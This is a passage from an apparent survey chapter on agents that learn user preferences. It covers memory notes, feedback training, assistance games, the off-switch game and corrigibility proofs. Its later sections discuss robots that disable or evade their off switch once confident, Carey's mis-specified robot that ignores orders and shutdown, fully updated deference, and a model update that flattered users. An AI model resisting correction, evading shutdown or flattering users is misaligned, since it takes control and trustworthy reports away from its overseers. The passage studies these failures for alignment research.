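What the agent chooses to show also affects how quickly it can learn. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that tailors summaries of reviews to each reader. When a simulated reader's interest gradually shifted from one aspect to another, the system's estimate lagged because feedback came only after each summary. A version that selected its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, probably because it was less likely to stick with its early choices.

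Researchers call the choice of speed the stability–plasticity trade-off. *AdaHome* (2026) measures both sides of it in a smart-home assistant, testing whether the assistant keeps to a stable routine, whether it returns to the routine after a temporary deviation, and whether and how quickly it adapts to a permanent change. A temporary deviation and a permanent change can begin with the same request, so no step size gives the right response to both. The user usually knows which it is, so the assistant can ask.

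### Asking before and accepting correction after

Liang and colleagues' agent, which served Kate her drinks, asks the user a question when its notes on them contain nothing relevant, and revises the notes after an objection. To find relevant notes, it picks out the few most similar to the instruction and the scene and condenses them. When it asks a question, it saves the answer before acting. If the user replies after it acts, a language model checks whether the reply contains anything personal, so that a "thank you" changes nothing, and summarises any objection as a short note.

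The agent then finds the existing note most similar to the new one. If the similarity is above a set threshold, a language model combines the two into a note that replaces the old one. Otherwise the agent stores the new note separately. Like a step size, this rule partly controls how much the estimate changes with each new piece of feedback. A merge can overturn a preference after a single correction. In one example, a note that a user called Avery liked herbal tea became a note that Avery's favourite was now coffee. If the agent had stored the correction separately, the old note would have stayed available for later searches.

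To test the agent, the researchers ran it through four phases:

1. It starts with no notes and learns from each user's feedback, going over the same tasks several times.
2. It does new tasks for the same users, without feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the tasks from phase 1 return with different right answers. The agent gets feedback again.
4. It does new tasks under the changed preferences, without feedback.

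All users were simulated. In the "embodied" tasks, the agent acted as a household robot that had to pick the right object or put it in the right place. Each of the 40 users had 30 tasks per phase, and a language model played each user from a written description. One user, Alex, drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. After the change in preferences, Alex wants an energy drink when drowsy.

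In the shopping tasks, the agent completed 45 tasks per phase for each of 20 users. In each task, it had to choose one of three products or buy nothing, and a product was acceptable only if the user accepted every listed feature. Many of the wrong products had only one feature the user rejected. A language model answered the agent's questions, and a fixed program judged the agent's purchases. The researchers changed the users' preferences by reshuffling which features they liked. In both kinds of task, the agent could ask at most one question.

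The researchers compared the full agent with one that only asked questions, one that learned only from corrections, and one with no memory. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each got right.

| Agent | Embodied, phase 2 | Embodied, phase 4 | Shopping, phase 2 | Shopping, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 ± 0.4 | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 27.8 ± 0.2 | 27.0 ± 0.4 |
| Questions only | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 0.5 | 56.0 ± 0.7 |
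| Corrections only | 67.9 ± 1.5 | 68.3 ± 1.2 | 38.9 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.8 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 ± 1.7 | 68.8 ± 1.3 | 41.3 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 1.1 |

In the embodied tasks, the score of the agent that only asked questions fell from 54.1 to 35.7 per cent after preferences changed, 9 points below the agent with no memory. Its old notes still looked relevant, so it kept acting on them instead of asking. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-4.1 raised the full agent's score in phase 4 to 78.8 per cent but didn't help the questions-only agent, which scored 35.1.

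In the shopping tasks, every agent with a memory did better after the change than before it, so there was no similar collapse. The questions-only agent improved from 34.4 to 56.0 per cent. Corrections still became more valuable after the change, when the full agent's lead over the questions-only agent grew from 7 to 14 percentage points.

Asking questions added little to the final scores of agents that also learned from corrections. In the embodied tasks, the two agents that accepted corrections had final scores within the margin of error of each other. Asking helped earlier, when the agent met a new user and would otherwise have had to guess.

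Liang and colleagues also extend their earlier result about switching preferences to tasks where the instruction is ambiguous. Suppose preferences switch at most *K* times over *T* tasks, a share *γ* of the tasks are ambiguous, and on each of those the agent asks *k* questions with *m* possible answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most of the order of

*K* + *γTm*^(−*k*).

The first term is the earlier bound of about one mistake per switch. The second is the number of ambiguous tasks times the chance that the agent still chooses wrongly after its questions. With 1,000 tasks, 5 switches and 200 ambiguous tasks, asking one four-way question per ambiguous task gives 5 + 50 = 55 mistakes. Asking a second question for each reduces the total to about 18.

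The proof assumes that people answer truthfully and without error, and that each question cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/*m* of what it was, whatever the answer. Like the earlier result, it also assumes that each correction is enough to keep the agent acting correctly on clear instructions until the next switch.

The choice of speed depends most on the assumption that corrections are truthful. An agent that rewrites its note after one correction is in effect using *α* = 1, which makes the running average as noisy as a single reading. If the train passenger mistakenly corrects one booking in 20, she makes 50 false corrections in 1,000 journeys. Each can cause at least one later mistake, so together they could easily do more damage than five real changes of preference.

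Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. Their simulated users were also unusually clear. In one published exchange, the user explains that their preferences have completely flipped and names the drink they now want. A real user may give less information, for example by cancelling a train booking without explaining why.

### When people want to be asked

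An agent that asks only when its notes are empty will miss cases where it has a note but should doubt it. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied what people want in those cases. They collected about 1,500 judgements on 500 dialogues in five languages, asking people to choose between replies that used different strategies. The user's stated preference either still held, had become uncertain (as when someone who likes savoury food mentions exploring local bakeries), or had been replaced by newer evidence.

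| Reply people preferred | Preference still holds | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switch to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Even when newer evidence had replaced the old preference, people chose simply to switch only about a quarter of the time. Most of the time they chose a question, a check or a set of options. This supports moving cautiously after a conflict, but the people were judging written dialogues and didn't have to answer the questions themselves. A passenger who gets a question every Monday morning may feel differently. Whether a question is worth her time also depends on how bad a wrong booking would be and on the value of deferring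 to her.

Dey and colleagues then tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the preference still held, the models' replies used an acceptable strategy 83 per cent of the time. This fell to 37 per cent when the preference was uncertain and 48 per cent when the user had revised it, mostly because the models kept acting on the old preference. Yet when the models chose from four written replies, two of them acceptable, they picked an acceptable one in 82 to 90 per cent of cases. When told which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95 per cent of turns. Their main difficulty was therefore choosing a strategy unprompted.

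Better prompts did not reliably fix this. Instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning tended to make the models more cautious overall, so they did better on uncertain preferences but worse on settled ones. Training worked better. Across four smaller models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable strategies from 48.0 to 55.5 per cent, and adding a reward for matching the model's internal representation of its strategy to people's choices raised it to 65.5 per cent.

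More feedback may not help an untrained model either. In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave assistants 104 calendar conflicts over a simulated year, with feedback after each decision. The assistants had to work out which meetings a fictional employee would put first. GPT-5's error rate averaged 35 per cent over the year and was only 9 per cent lower, in relative terms, in the last quarter than in the first. One assistant with an added memory got worse. The researchers then trained an agent to keep and revise a short list of decision strategies, which cut its error rate by 76 per cent between the first quarter and the last. The models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make better use of feedback.

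An agent that offers help unprompted has a further problem, because it gets no feedback on an offer it doesn't make. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) describe Coco, a desktop assistant that watches a user's screen and learns when to step in. They warn that if Coco learned only from whether people accepted or rejected its offers, it might learn to make fewer offers and then receive even less feedback. To counter this, Coco looks back for moments when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and treats its earlier silence as a mistake. They acknowledge that these moments are only possible opportunities to help, since the user never confirmed wanting help.

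### Learning from conversations by changing the model

Notes leave the model unchanged. Developers can instead use people's reactions to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* using WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They found that in 26.5 per cent of messages, users retried a request and included feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25 per cent of messages were positive feedback, so a system that learned only from praise would ignore most of the feedback.

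Jin and colleagues first had a language model summarise each user's long-term history as a short description, which they call a persona. They then built training pairs, each with a better and a worse response, in two ways. For messages with feedback, the model rewrote its unsatisfactory answer to follow what the user had said, and the rewrite became the better response. For requests without feedback, the model wrote 64 answers, a reward model scored them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. Training then made the better response more likely relative to the worse one, given the conversation and the persona.

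The researchers tested the trained models on held-out conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 judged each new answer against ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often the new answer won when each model first wrote a persona from the user's history.

| Training | Fits the user | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
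| Rewards that ignore the persona | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

Much of the overall gain came from training that used no personal information. Training with rewards that ignored the persona raised the overall win rate by 17 points, and basing the rewards on the persona added another 4. Personal information had a larger effect on how well answers fitted the user, adding about 8 points for each method. Giving the untrained model a persona raised its score for fit only from 38.2 to 39.8 per cent, and its overall score fell slightly.

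In a small study, ten people each judged 50 turns. They preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama model 72.6 per cent of the time, and preferred the model trained on persona-based rewards to the original 74.0 per cent of the time. The guided-rewrite method also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, though in that experiment the team simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematics.

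Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed set of conversations, so their results don't show how fast a model could adapt when a person's preferences change. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tested this by updating a model while it talked to simulated users. After each user message, the model recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its last answer if it had already seen that message. Training encourages the words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and objects, the extra words become less likely, so training discourages them.

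The size of the update therefore depends on what the user says. If someone receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, the new message has little to do with the draft, so the model hardly changes. A fixed *α* would give every message the same weight. Varying the update size filters out irrelevant messages but not mistaken ones, since a confident complaint about a good answer can still produce a large update.

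In one experiment, the model learned to write for a user who liked concise, casual answers suited to beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. In another, the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. In a third, they introduced three compatible preferences one after another, for 500 interactions each, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. Language models played both the users and the judges, so the feedback had little of the inconsistency that makes fast updates risky. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that their method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

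### One value model per person or one for everyone

A company with many passengers could learn one value model from all of them or a separate model for each. A shared model gets far more feedback, so it can learn quickly even from people who rarely comment. But it converges on an average that may suit few passengers.

Suppose the weight passengers give to cheapness varies around the average with a standard deviation of 0.15, and one reading of a passenger's weight has an error of 0.2. After one reading from a new passenger, the shared average is a better guess than her own result, but from the second reading her own results are more accurate. The assistant does best by combining the two. If both spreads are bell-shaped and her weight stays fixed, her own results should make up *n* ÷ (*n* + 1.8) of the estimate after *n* readings, and the shared average should make up the rest. Her share is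 36 per cent after one reading and 85 per cent after ten.

Jin and colleagues' system is a rough version of this combination, with shared weights and a separate persona for each user. They found that training on 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from only 10, so a shared model benefits from more varied users as well as more data. Giving everyone the same answers would serve some users poorly, because 60 per cent of the 5,000 users in their data seemed to prefer expert-level responses, while 24 per cent wanted responses a beginner could follow.

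*Jev-DLC* (2026) describes a system that picks from a fixed set of actions. The user either accepts each choice or replaces it with a named alternative, and this feedback updates a small record that affects only that user's later decisions. Keeping separate records limits the damage from bad feedback, because a careless or malicious user can spoil only their own. An error in shared weights affects every user, as happened in 2025 when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter its users.

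### Updating at once or in batches

Whichever model it updates, the agent can learn from each piece of feedback as it arrives or wait and learn from several together. The average of 20 independent readings has a twentieth of the variance of a single reading. But if a passenger travels once a week, the agent would wait nearly five months to learn anything from 20 trips, and she may have to cancel the same kind of booking repeatedly in the meantime.

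A batch also gives developers a chance to remove bad data. In Jin and colleagues' tests, training on guided rewrites improved the overall win rate by about 23 points when they used reward models to filter out poor examples, and by only 2.5 points when they didn't. But filtering can also discard real preferences. Jin and colleagues count signals "misaligned with common expectations" as noise, and some of those may come from people who want something unusual.

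Coco combines immediate and batched updates. It adds to its memory as it watches the user, but waits for quiet periods to change how it makes decisions. Small revisions can start after a minute of inactivity, while full adaptation waits until the computer has been idle for longer or the user turns observation off. The delay is mainly to keep learning from competing with the assistant for the computer's processing power.

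Ten people used Coco for a week. Its F1 score, which falls if Coco interrupts when people don't want help or misses moments when they do, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. This shows that Coco can learn a person's habits within a week, but the study was too short to test how well it adapts when those habits change.

The train assistant could divide its learning in the same way. If the passenger says she has a heavy suitcase, it can save a note at once and book the direct train that day. It can leave that journey out when it next updates *w*, since the suitcase explains her choice. If she cancels three slow trains in a month without giving a reason, it can ask whether she now cares more about comfort, and make a larger change to *w* if she says yes.

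## Acting, asking or deferring while still uncertain

A passenger who has cancelled three slow trains in a month probably cares more about comfort than she used to. An assistant that books her travel can't be certain of this, but it still has to get her to a meeting on Monday. It can book the train that its model of her values ranks first, ask her a question, or propose a booking and wait for her approval. Acting alone risks a wrong booking. Asking or waiting for approval takes up her time and relies on her judgement.

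### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put these choices into one model, the assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible values for a parameter *θ*, which describes what the human wants;
- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and *θ*;
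- a starting distribution over states and *θ*, which both players know;
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The first state and *θ* are drawn at random, and only the human sees *θ*. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both get the same reward *r*, but the robot can't observe its value. The best pair of policies has the highest expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …. For the train assistant, *θ* is the weight the passenger puts on cheapness, and her actions include cancelling.

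Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can reach this maximum with policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief (the probability it gives to each *θ*). The robot can therefore discard the history of the game as long as it keeps an accurate value model. The result assumes that the players can agree on their policies before the human sees *θ*, but passengers and booking assistants never make such an agreement.

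A question is worth asking because the robot receives the human's reward, and her answer may lead it to choose a better action. If the robot already knew *θ*, her answer would not change its choice of action. The definition contains no separate bonus for asking questions.

The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she values a paperclip at *θ* and a staple at 1 − *θ*. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best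 pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever *θ* is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

In simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned more from a human who chose her demonstrations to teach it than from one who collected as much reward as she could. The second human went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else.

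People who know that an assistant is learning may therefore choose differently than they would alone, and an assistant that ignores this will learn less from them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit for a robot that treats each action as ordinary behaviour. Suppose a passenger who wants comfort always takes the direct train, while an indifferent passenger picks either train at random. If the assistant starts with even odds and sees a passenger take the direct train, the probability that she wants comfort rises only to two-thirds, even if the assistant assumes that she never makes mistakes. But if the assistant knows that she is trying to teach it, it can learn more from the same choice, because it can reason that an indifferent passenger would have taken the slow train to avoid a misunderstanding.

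### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. The robot has an action in mind. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot doesn't. The robot can switch itself off, act at once without giving her a chance to intervene, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Any outcome in which the robot is off is worth 0.

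Suppose the train assistant is considering a non-refundable ticket. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the ticket being worth +4 to the passenger and 0.4 to it being worth −5.

| What the assistant does | If the ticket is worth +4 | If the ticket is worth −5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it | +4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes it to a passenger who judges correctly | +4 | 0 | 2.4 |

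Waiting is worth 2.0 more than buying, because she prevents a loss of 5 in the 40 per cent of cases where the ticket is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a human who always judges correctly, whatever it believes about the action. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The argument holds only if her decision is linked to what the ticket is worth. If she approved tickets by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, and the assistant would do better to buy without waiting. Similarly, a robot that treats its off switch as a random hazard has no reason to leave the switch working.

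Real passengers fall between a perfect judge and a coin. If she errs with probability *e*, whether the ticket is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 4 − 0.4 × *e* × 5 = 2.4 − 4.4*e*.

Waiting is worth more than 0.4 as long as *e* is below about 0.45, so the assistant should wait for anyone who judges noticeably better than chance. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief the robot might hold and to people who err at different rates on good and bad actions. If a passenger blocks half of the good tickets and all of the bad ones, waiting is worth 1.2. If the passenger approves everything without reading it, waiting is worth 0.4, the same as buying.

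Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume noisily rational choice, under which people err less often when more is at stake. At *β* = 1, waiting is worth 2.34. She would have to choose almost at random, with *β* below about 0.04, before buying became the better option. They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is bell-shaped, with mean *μ* and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × *D* − |*μ*| × *P*.

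*D* is how sharply the person's chance of approving the action rises with its value, averaged over the robot's belief about that value. *P* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her reliability. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly certain what it should do, and the toddler judges badly, so the car shouldn't let the child switch it off.

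Waiting also takes up her time. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 2.18, so a request for approval is worthwhile only if the burden on her is less than 1.78 on the same scale. For a purchase with a tenth of the stakes, the limit is about 0.18, which an interruption could easily exceed. An agent that asks whenever its notes are empty, as in the experiment with simulated households and shoppers, ignores how bad a mistake would be. A good question can also help with later decisions. Her approval settles only one ticket, but if she says she now cares more about comfort, the assistant can use that on every later journey.

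Making an agent as unsure as possible for the sake of safety can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced that value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. For example, an assistant with no idea which of 50 trains its user would like can wait for approval, but it doesn't know which train to propose.

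Too little uncertainty is worse for oversight. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates a human's preferences from what she communicates. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper's example assumes that the human and the robot start from the same prior and both know this, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely in practice.

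### When the agent has learned enough to stop deferring

Each answer she gives reduces the value of the next one. Suppose she errs 5 per cent of the time and approves one ticket of this kind. Her approval multiplies the odds that such tickets are good by 19, so the probability rises from 0.60 to about 0.97. With a little more evidence it reaches 0.98. Buying the ticket is then worth

0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 5 = 3.82,

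and waiting for her is worth

0.98 × 0.95 × 4 − 0.02 × 0.05 × 5 = 3.72.

The assistant expects her to block a good ticket on 4.9 per cent of journeys and a bad one on only 1.9 per cent, so it stops asking. This happens once the probability passes about 0.96, which takes only one approval in this example.

In an assistance game, the agent defers because the human has information it lacks. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from her, it has no further reason to defer, and it treats an order to stop as one more piece of evidence to weigh against the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference. People most need an off switch when the agent's learning has gone wrong, but the agent may still be confident then.

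Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own results support part of this objection. As the robot's uncertainty falls to zero, so does the advantage of waiting, and a robot that is certain what an action is worth waits only for a human who never errs. They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

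If the assistant's value model is right, it should stop asking, and each ticket it buys on its own gains the passenger 0.10. But suppose that the 0.98 comes from a faulty assumption and only 60 per cent of these tickets are good. Buying is then worth 0.4 and waiting 2.18, so each purchase leaves her 1.78 worse off than waiting would. A 10 per cent chance of such a fault should be enough to make the assistant keep asking, because the overall probability of a good ticket would then be 0.94, below the point where it stops. But an assistant whose model doesn't allow for the fault will still put the probability at 0.98 and stop asking.

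### When disobedience helps

Unconditional obedience has drawbacks too. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order in each round and decides whether to follow it. They measure how much more reward it earns than it would by always obeying. If the robot has the right model of the human and acts on its average estimate of her weights, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. Over time it learns to follow only the orders that are best for her. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, though it learns more slowly from them because their orders are noisier evidence.

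These results change when the robot's model leaves something out. In simulations, the human cared about a fixed set of features and the robot tracked either too few or too many. A robot that tracked too few disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always followed orders. A robot that tracked extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still ended up doing as well as possible.

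For example, the passenger who hates arriving after midnight orders the early train, which costs more than the late one and is no more comfortable. If the assistant tracks only price and comfort, and assumes that nobody objects to a lower fare, no weighting of those two features would make the early train the better choice. It will treat her order as a mistake and book the late train, however often she repeats it. If it also tracked arrival time, it could explain her order and would have a reason to follow it.

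Milli and colleagues compare two robots that estimate a person's weights from her orders. The first combines her orders with a prior, while the second uses only the weights that best explain her orders. The second robot is at least as obedient to her first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her weights. A wrong *β* doesn't change its actions, because changing *β* multiplies all the estimated weights by the same amount and so doesn't change how they rank the actions. A wrong *β* can change the first robot's actions, because *β* determines how much her orders count relative to the prior.

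*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error can make an agent ignore orders even while it remains unsure what the human wants. In the paper's main example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 if *θ* is 0 and −50 if *θ* is 1, and the two values are equally likely. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth 54 when *θ* is 1.

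A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever it believes about *θ*, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Her orders may change its belief about *θ* but not its action. A shutdown button doesn't help either if the robot decides whether to obey it. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot has the error and *θ* is 1, she loses 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so the game has a negative expected value however she plays it.

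Carey works through only the sign error in detail, but notes that trivial changes to the example would show a wrong prior causing the same failure. The theorems about deference are still valid, but they assume the agent has the correct probabilities for *θ*. A designer who could guarantee that would have much less need for an off switch.

### Keeping the agent open to correction

Milli and colleagues' results suggest giving the agent more features and hypotheses than it seems to need. They also describe a way for the agent to check whether its model is missing something. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and works out whether it would have followed each one if that order had been the first it received. If it often would not have, its model probably leaves out something that the person giving the orders cares about, so the robot keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten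 orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The check misses errors that affect the prediction and the action in the same way. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human keeps choosing the good one and the robot's predictions look perfect, but once the initial period is over, the robot does the bad one every time. Carey also doubts that designers can make the set of hypotheses wide enough, because no computer can reason through every possible world and set of values. Programmers will have to use shortcuts, and any of these may contain the error.

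A wide set of hypotheses may also shrink. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers self-modifying agents that might drop concepts that don't help with their current task. If an agent can no longer represent consent, for example, it will treat a complaint about consent as noise or an isolated exception. The paper presents this as a theoretical risk and doesn't claim to have shown it in deployed systems.

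A more hopeful reply is that a learner whose values are roughly right will correct itself. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, has argued for a version of this. An agent can work out that people want to be able to correct it without knowing everything they value. If it acts on that preference, their corrections will improve the rest of its value model. In the ticket example, waiting was 0.10 worse than buying when the probability of a good ticket was 0.98. If having the final say is worth more than 0.10 to the passenger, whichever ticket she gets, an assistant that knows this will keep asking.

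This works only if the agent's errors are elsewhere. A robot with Carey's sign error would take the risky action even if the human placed a modest value on having control. An agent may also learn that the human likes to be asked and still decide, when the stakes are high, that the benefits of acting alone outweigh that preference. The argument makes it plausible that small errors will shrink, but it doesn't establish how small they have to be at the start.

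Another approach is to make the agent obey an order to stop without evaluating it. In Carey's example, suppose the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. Her payoff is 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it has the error, so the game's expected value is 0.9. But the robot may find a way to avoid the situations in which she can press the button. A large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward equal to what it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button would slightly lower its total reward, but fails if avoiding the button would slightly raise it. Carey concludes that designers should build a small shutdown module that they can verify separately and that still works when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

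Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds the priority into the agent's goals. ("Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown.) The agent has five separate scores, in this order of importance:

1. Deference, which is +1 if it waits for the human and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything it tells her is true and −1 otherwise.
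4. Caution, which penalises it for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
5. The ordinary reward for the task, which lies between −*B* and *B*.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights *α*₁ to *α*₅ have to fall steeply enough that a lower score can't outweigh a higher one, and the main condition is

*α*₁ > *α*₃ + ½*α*₄ + *Bα*₅.

For tickets worth between −5 and 5, weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions in the easiest case. Waiting then gains the assistant 46 more points for deference than buying does, while buying could gain it at most 45 more points from truthfulness, caution and the task combined. Nayebi proves that in a single round such an agent always waits when it can. The assistant would therefore propose the ticket and wait whether the probability was 0.6, 0.98 or 1.

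This removes the incentive behind fully updated deference, but the resulting loss depends on how often the person errs. At a probability of 0.98, waiting for a passenger who errs 5 per cent of the time costs her 0.10 per ticket and takes up her time, while waiting for one who errs 40 per cent of the time costs about 1.5 per ticket. An agent that always waits also gives up the gains that Milli and colleagues found from sensible disobedience. Carey similarly argues that having an agent defer whenever it has the option of shutting down defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

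Always waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the standard for corrigibility and still harm people on average. To show that his agent leaves the human at least as well off overall, he adds two assumptions. She must switch the agent off whenever she has reason to expect that letting it continue would be worse, and switching it off must not be harmful on average. The first assumption fails if a passenger approves everything without reading it, and the second can fail if switching off a car makes it stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

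In practice the agent would have to learn some of these scores, and learned scores contain errors. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning. He reports a similar guarantee for agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent that an attacker has modified, since no general method can decide whether such an agent will ever break the rules. Developers would still have to make the deference score accurate in situations that their data doesn't cover. That is a narrower task than learning everything she values, but errors in the deference score would be the most serious because it outranks the other scores.

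### Larger games and fallible people

These arguments use games with one decision and a few possible values of *θ*. Larger games are hard to solve because the best policy depends on what the human would do under every possible *θ*. The original method compares plans that each assign the human an action for every *θ*. With five actions and ten values of *θ*, there are almost ten million plans to compare at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human already knows *θ* to avoid this exponential growth without losing the best solution. Its method also allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger games it could solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

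*AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a game based on Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told what the structure is. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so no assistant could store a separate probability for each. The training method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and planning ahead. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, which lets the assistant plan while it is still unsure of the goal.

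The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated builder that imitated human play, on structures it had not seen in training. It was more effective than an assistant trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers use for RLHF. In a separate study, real people needed fewer actions to finish a building with the assistant's help. An assistant in this game has to work out the goal in order to help, whereas a policy trained with RLHF learns to find out what a particular user wants only if the reward model favours answers that do so. The results show that assistance games can work with a vast number of goals, but the game doesn't test whether the assistant would accept an order to stop that it believed was mistaken.

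Other work models the human more realistically. Earlier models of teaching assumed that she could see the robot's belief and choose her actions to correct it. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Shi and colleagues, drops this assumption, so she has to infer the robot's belief from its actions. The method keeps 100 guesses about that belief, gives more weight to those that predict the robot's latest action, and then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights.

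They tested it with simulated, noisily rational humans in two small worlds. In one, a human and a robot choose ingredients for a dish that only the human knows, and in the other they move around a grid to collect rewards. In the largest cooking tasks, with up to ten recipes and six ingredients, the new method earned the highest average reward of the four methods they compared.

They also varied how reliably the human chose. At *β* = 0.5, her actions were so random that the robot never settled on her goal. At higher values, her estimate of the robot's belief matched its actual belief after about 260 steps for *β* = 1, 140 for *β* = 5 and 80 for *β* = 10. But the robot's final belief about her goal was more accurate at *β* = 5 than at *β* = 10. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational humans are worse at choosing actions that teach. The human can therefore estimate the robot's belief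 correctly while the robot is still partly wrong about what she wants.

Adding a second robot makes the pattern harder to predict. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) analyses two robots that can each ask a human to choose for them. When the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases one robot asked for supervision more often as the human became less reliable, whereas the single robot in the ticket example asks less often.

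The simulated humans in Li and colleagues' tests made mistakes according to the same formula the robot used to interpret them, so the tests don't cover habits such as always clicking the first train in the list.

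## Preventing the agent from steering what it learns

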